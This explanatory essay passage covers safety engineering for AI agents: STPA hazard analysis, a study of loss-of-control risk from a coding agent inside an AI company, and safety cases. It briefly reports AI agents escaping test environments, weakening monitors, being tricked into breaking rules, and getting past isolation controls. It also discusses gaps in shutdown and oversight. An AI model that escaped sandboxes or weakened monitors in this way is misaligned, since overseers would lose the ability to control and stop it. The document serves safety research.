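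Another objection is that AI improves gradually, so developers can find and correct mistakes while the stakes are low. Byrnes compares this to checking whether a nuclear weapon will ignite the atmosphere by first testing one with a tenth of the yield. Even if the smaller weapon didn't ignite the atmosphere, the larger one still could.

The comparison is fair only if the worst failures have no milder versions that appear first. Some do have them. Agents have already escaped test environments and weakened their monitors without causing a catastrophe, and their developers learned from these incidents. But a failure that requires abilities no agent has yet, or one that a capable system postpones, would come without such a warning.

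### Reliability and robustness

A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed starting with narrow tasks. Developers might, for example, make a language model's single answers withstand certain kinds of attack 99.99 per cent of the time. Vehicle engineers do useful work without solving every problem that traffic causes, and the commenter expected that AI engineers could do the same.

Byrnes replied that this was like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 kilometres an hour. The car could be 99.99 per cent reliable there and almost useless at high speed in cold rain. He distinguishes *reliability*, which means doing a specific thing dependably in a specific situation, from *robustness*, which means continuing to work when the situation changes. He thinks language models are much more reliable than robust. As evidence, he points out that after years of work, users could still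 trick every one of them into breaking its rules.

A calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks under test conditions. In use, one task in 100 is unlike anything in the tests, and the agent fails half of those:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0051, or about 1 in 200

The agent fails about 50 times as often as the tests suggested. Making it ten times more reliable under test conditions would hardly help, because it would still fail on about 1 in 200 tasks. Halving the share of unfamiliar tasks would nearly halve the failures.

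The commenter's plan can therefore work for an agent whose employer keeps it on familiar tasks, just as a freeway-only lorry stays on freeways. It can't work for the agent that founds a company, because that job consists of unfamiliar tasks. For that agent, Byrnes sees no substitute for understanding the system well enough to predict what it will do in untested conditions.

### Starting from unwanted outcomes

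Another commenter recommended Leveson's methods because they require people to specify the unwanted outcomes, not everything the system should do. For example, if lightning must never strike a device, then being outdoors in a thunderstorm is a state to design against, whatever the device's task.

Leveson's STPA turns this idea into a step-by-step method. Suppose the reactor plant assigns an agent to clear withdrawn procedures from the archive and gives it permission to delete files.

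The analysts begin with the *losses* the plant will not accept, such as an injured technician. They then look for *hazards* that could lead to an injury. One is a withdrawn procedure left in the archive, where a technician may follow it. Another is a job with no procedure in the archive, so the technician has to improvise.

Next the analysts draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The archive manager instructs the agent, and the agent sends delete commands to the archive. The agent gets a list of files and a register of current procedures, and the manager gets a log of deletions. The analysts also note that, to act safely, the agent has to know which files are withdrawn and whether their replacements have arrived.

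They then ask four questions about each command to find the *unsafe control actions*. For "delete", the answers might be:

| When could the command be unsafe? | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it | A withdrawn procedure stays in the archive |
| The agent gives it | The agent deletes a procedure that is still in force |
| The timing or order is wrong | The agent deletes the old revision before the new one arrives |
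| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent keeps deleting after the manager cancels the job |

Finally, the analysts look for *causal scenarios*. The archive could end up without a procedure for a job in four different ways:

- The agent has the right information but decides badly. It knows that the new revision will arrive tomorrow, but its instructions are to finish today.
- The agent has the wrong information. The register lists the new revision as current from the moment an engineer approves it, a day before anyone files it.
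- The commands go wrong on the way. The agent sends them in the right order, but a queue carries them out in another.
- The archive reacts unexpectedly. It stores both revisions under one entry, so deleting the old one also deletes the new one.

In the second scenario, the register, the agent and the archive may all work exactly as their designers intended.

The analysts turn the hazard into a constraint that nobody may delete an old revision until the archive holds a readable copy of the new one. A short conventional program can enforce that, and another can keep deleted files for 30 days in case of mistakes. Both work regardless of how the agent reached its decision, and neither requires a complete description of what a good archive assistant does.

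### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a more serious case, an agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They modelled a generic company from public documents, mainly those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and assumed it already had monitoring, human code review and restricted test environments.

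Their model has three controllers: the safety team, a software engineer and the agent. The safety team and the engineer can each shut the agent down. The engineer can also send it messages and change its permissions, and the safety team can replace its output with that of a trusted model. The agent can write code and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. The researchers found 22 unsafe versions of these seven control actions. A language model suggested about 250 causes, and after these were checked, a second copy of the model grouped them into 35 types.

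Many of the causes concern the shutdown command. Staff may recognise the danger but have to wait for approval, or the warning may be stuck in a queue. Programs the agent started may keep running after it stops. Withdrawing the agent's permissions can also fail if it still holds a login token the company issued.

Delay is a good example of what the method adds. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reported a 30-minute delay in reviewing what its internal coding agents do. An agent that makes one change every ten seconds would make 180 changes in that time. Even if the model and the monitor both passed their own tests, the shutdown would come too late.

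The researchers also used a method for finding danger in ordinary work. For example, reviewers see the agent's explanation together with its code, so they tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Safeguards can also loosen together over several months, as staff remove alarms that have never caught anything and grant more exceptions to the rules. These failures share a cause, because the same pressure to work faster weakens every barrier. The method assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so it doesn't cover an agent that tries to evade them.

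Carlucci and colleagues don't claim that any of these problems has occurred at a particular company. They don't rank the problems, because nobody has published the frequencies they would need. They also expect that other analysts would draw a different control structure. Their study is good evidence that STPA produces specific questions about an AI company's safeguards, but showing that the answers prevent accidents would require the company's own records.

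### What STPA still has to list

STPA doesn't require a list of failure states, but analysts still have to list losses, hazards, commands, the circumstances that make each command unsafe, and causes. Asking four questions about each of seven commands gives 28 combinations, which a team can easily work through. The list of causes, however, is as open-ended as in any other hazard analysis.

The list of commands is short partly because "run shell commands" covers almost anything a computer can do. Carlucci and colleagues describe the main unsafe version of this command as running commands that go beyond the assigned task. An engineer can apply that description only if she knows where the task ends, so she still needs the missing specification. She can divide the command into narrower actions with clearer limits, such as deleting files, sending data and changing permissions. But an agent that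 writes its own tools can add to that list, and the company founder would also hire people and sign contracts.

Even the short table has a possible gap. The researchers entered nothing under "stopped too soon or applied too long" for any of the seven commands, although a shell command that stops halfway could delete files without replacing them. Elsewhere in the analysis, they did find a similar case, where a shutdown interrupts the agent after it deletes files but before it replaces them.

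### What AI companies have adopted

AI companies now publish documents much like the one Achiam wanted, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. A commenter on Byrnes's post says writing such documents is a large part of safety work on systems like ChatGPT. They cover what a model should do when someone asks for a bioweapon or medical advice, or asks whether it is conscious, and they grow as models become more capable.

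Achiam also asked for acceptable error rates. Testers can easily recognise a failure under a rule against helping with bioweapons, but they also need to know whether the company would accept one failure in 1,000 attempts or only one in a million. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets the stricter limit takes 1,000 times as many tests.

Companies also report incidents. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes hacking tests in which its models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the research systems of OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI concludes that the industry needs stronger safety and security standards. Such reports are a first step toward correcting failures, but some incidents remain unexplained. Carlucci and colleagues also quote Anthropic's statement that it had not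 evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models.

The newest method borrowed from safety engineering is the *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI thinks they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability adds complexity.

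OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It describes safeguards for three stages (research, use by staff and public release), with a review before a model moves from one to the next. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

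The automatic stop is the stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on a person's decision. The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, so they help little if the warning takes half an hour to arrive.

OpenAI still makes the main decisions itself. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI adds outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce under the programme described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive.

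Audrey Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders also can't check whether a safety case describes the model they are using. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, whose makers increasingly let anyone use a digital fingerprint to confirm that a released program matches its source. Without such a check, a company could replace the model after the assessment, and nobody outside would know that the evidence was out of date.

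### What safety-case specialists expect

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) summarise the engineering of a critical system in eight steps:

1. Describe the environment.
2. State what the system must do in it.
3. Look for hazards.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that those requirements deal with all the hazards.
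6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the requirements.
8. Bring the evidence together in a safety case.

Machine learning makes steps 6 and 7 difficult, because nobody knows in detail how a trained model works. General-purpose models make the first five steps difficult as well, because their developers don't know what people will use them for. This is a serious problem, since Bloomfield and Rushby trace all modern aircraft failures to mistakes in deciding what to require, at step 5 and sometimes earlier, and none to step 7. The aircraft industry made these mistakes despite having decades of experience and well-defined products. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the danger from a single faulty sensor.

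They propose analysing representative uses. A model's developer can't carry out the first five steps for every customer, but the plant can do so for its archive agent. They also want well-verified guards around the model, and they call relying on adjustments to the model itself "the fox guarding the henhouse". They say random tests and *red-teaming*, in which people try to make a system misbehave, give only "very low confidence" because no theory connects the results to untested cases.

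They prefer arguments from design where available. A civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because it doesn't contain enough fissile material, and that is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. Similarly, an agent that has no means of changing its monitor is a better basis for a safety case than one that left its monitor alone in 1,000 tests.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York, examines how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. It criticises two influential proposals, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), for concentrating on the decision to release a model. A developer following that approach tests the finished model and argues that it is safe because no serious problem appeared. Aircraft, they write, are safe because of decisions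 engineers made throughout their design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until they retire the system. It should include a hazard log and a record of who accepted each remaining risk. OpenAI's September guidelines partly satisfy this, because they apply during training as well as at release.

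The York proposal also has difficulties. The usual risk ratings don't work if the possible harm is the end of humanity, because even a negligible probability then gives an unlimited risk. Feakins and colleagues therefore turn to the British rule that companies must reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Somebody must still judge what is reasonable, and at present that would usually be the developer.

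A practising systems safety engineer who works on autonomous machines made a related complaint in 2026. The engineer considers benchmarks and red-teaming valuable but doesn't accept them as assurance, which also requires independent challenge, legal accountability and plans for problems after release. On specifications, the engineer is closer to Byrnes than to Achiam. In one fairly well-bounded project, the engineer's team was dismayed by how many ways a machine could abuse any value they had not fully specified. The engineer concludes that nobody can make a system safe just by writing better rules, and recommends restricted domains and several layers of control. The engineer also criticises safety engineers who assume their methods will transfer unchanged or who refuse to take AI risk seriously.

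The engineer's questions for AI companies include who has the authority to halt a deployment. Carlucci and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks with the requirements of a complete control structure. They found provisions for pausing or restricting a model, but no statement of who has the power to do so.
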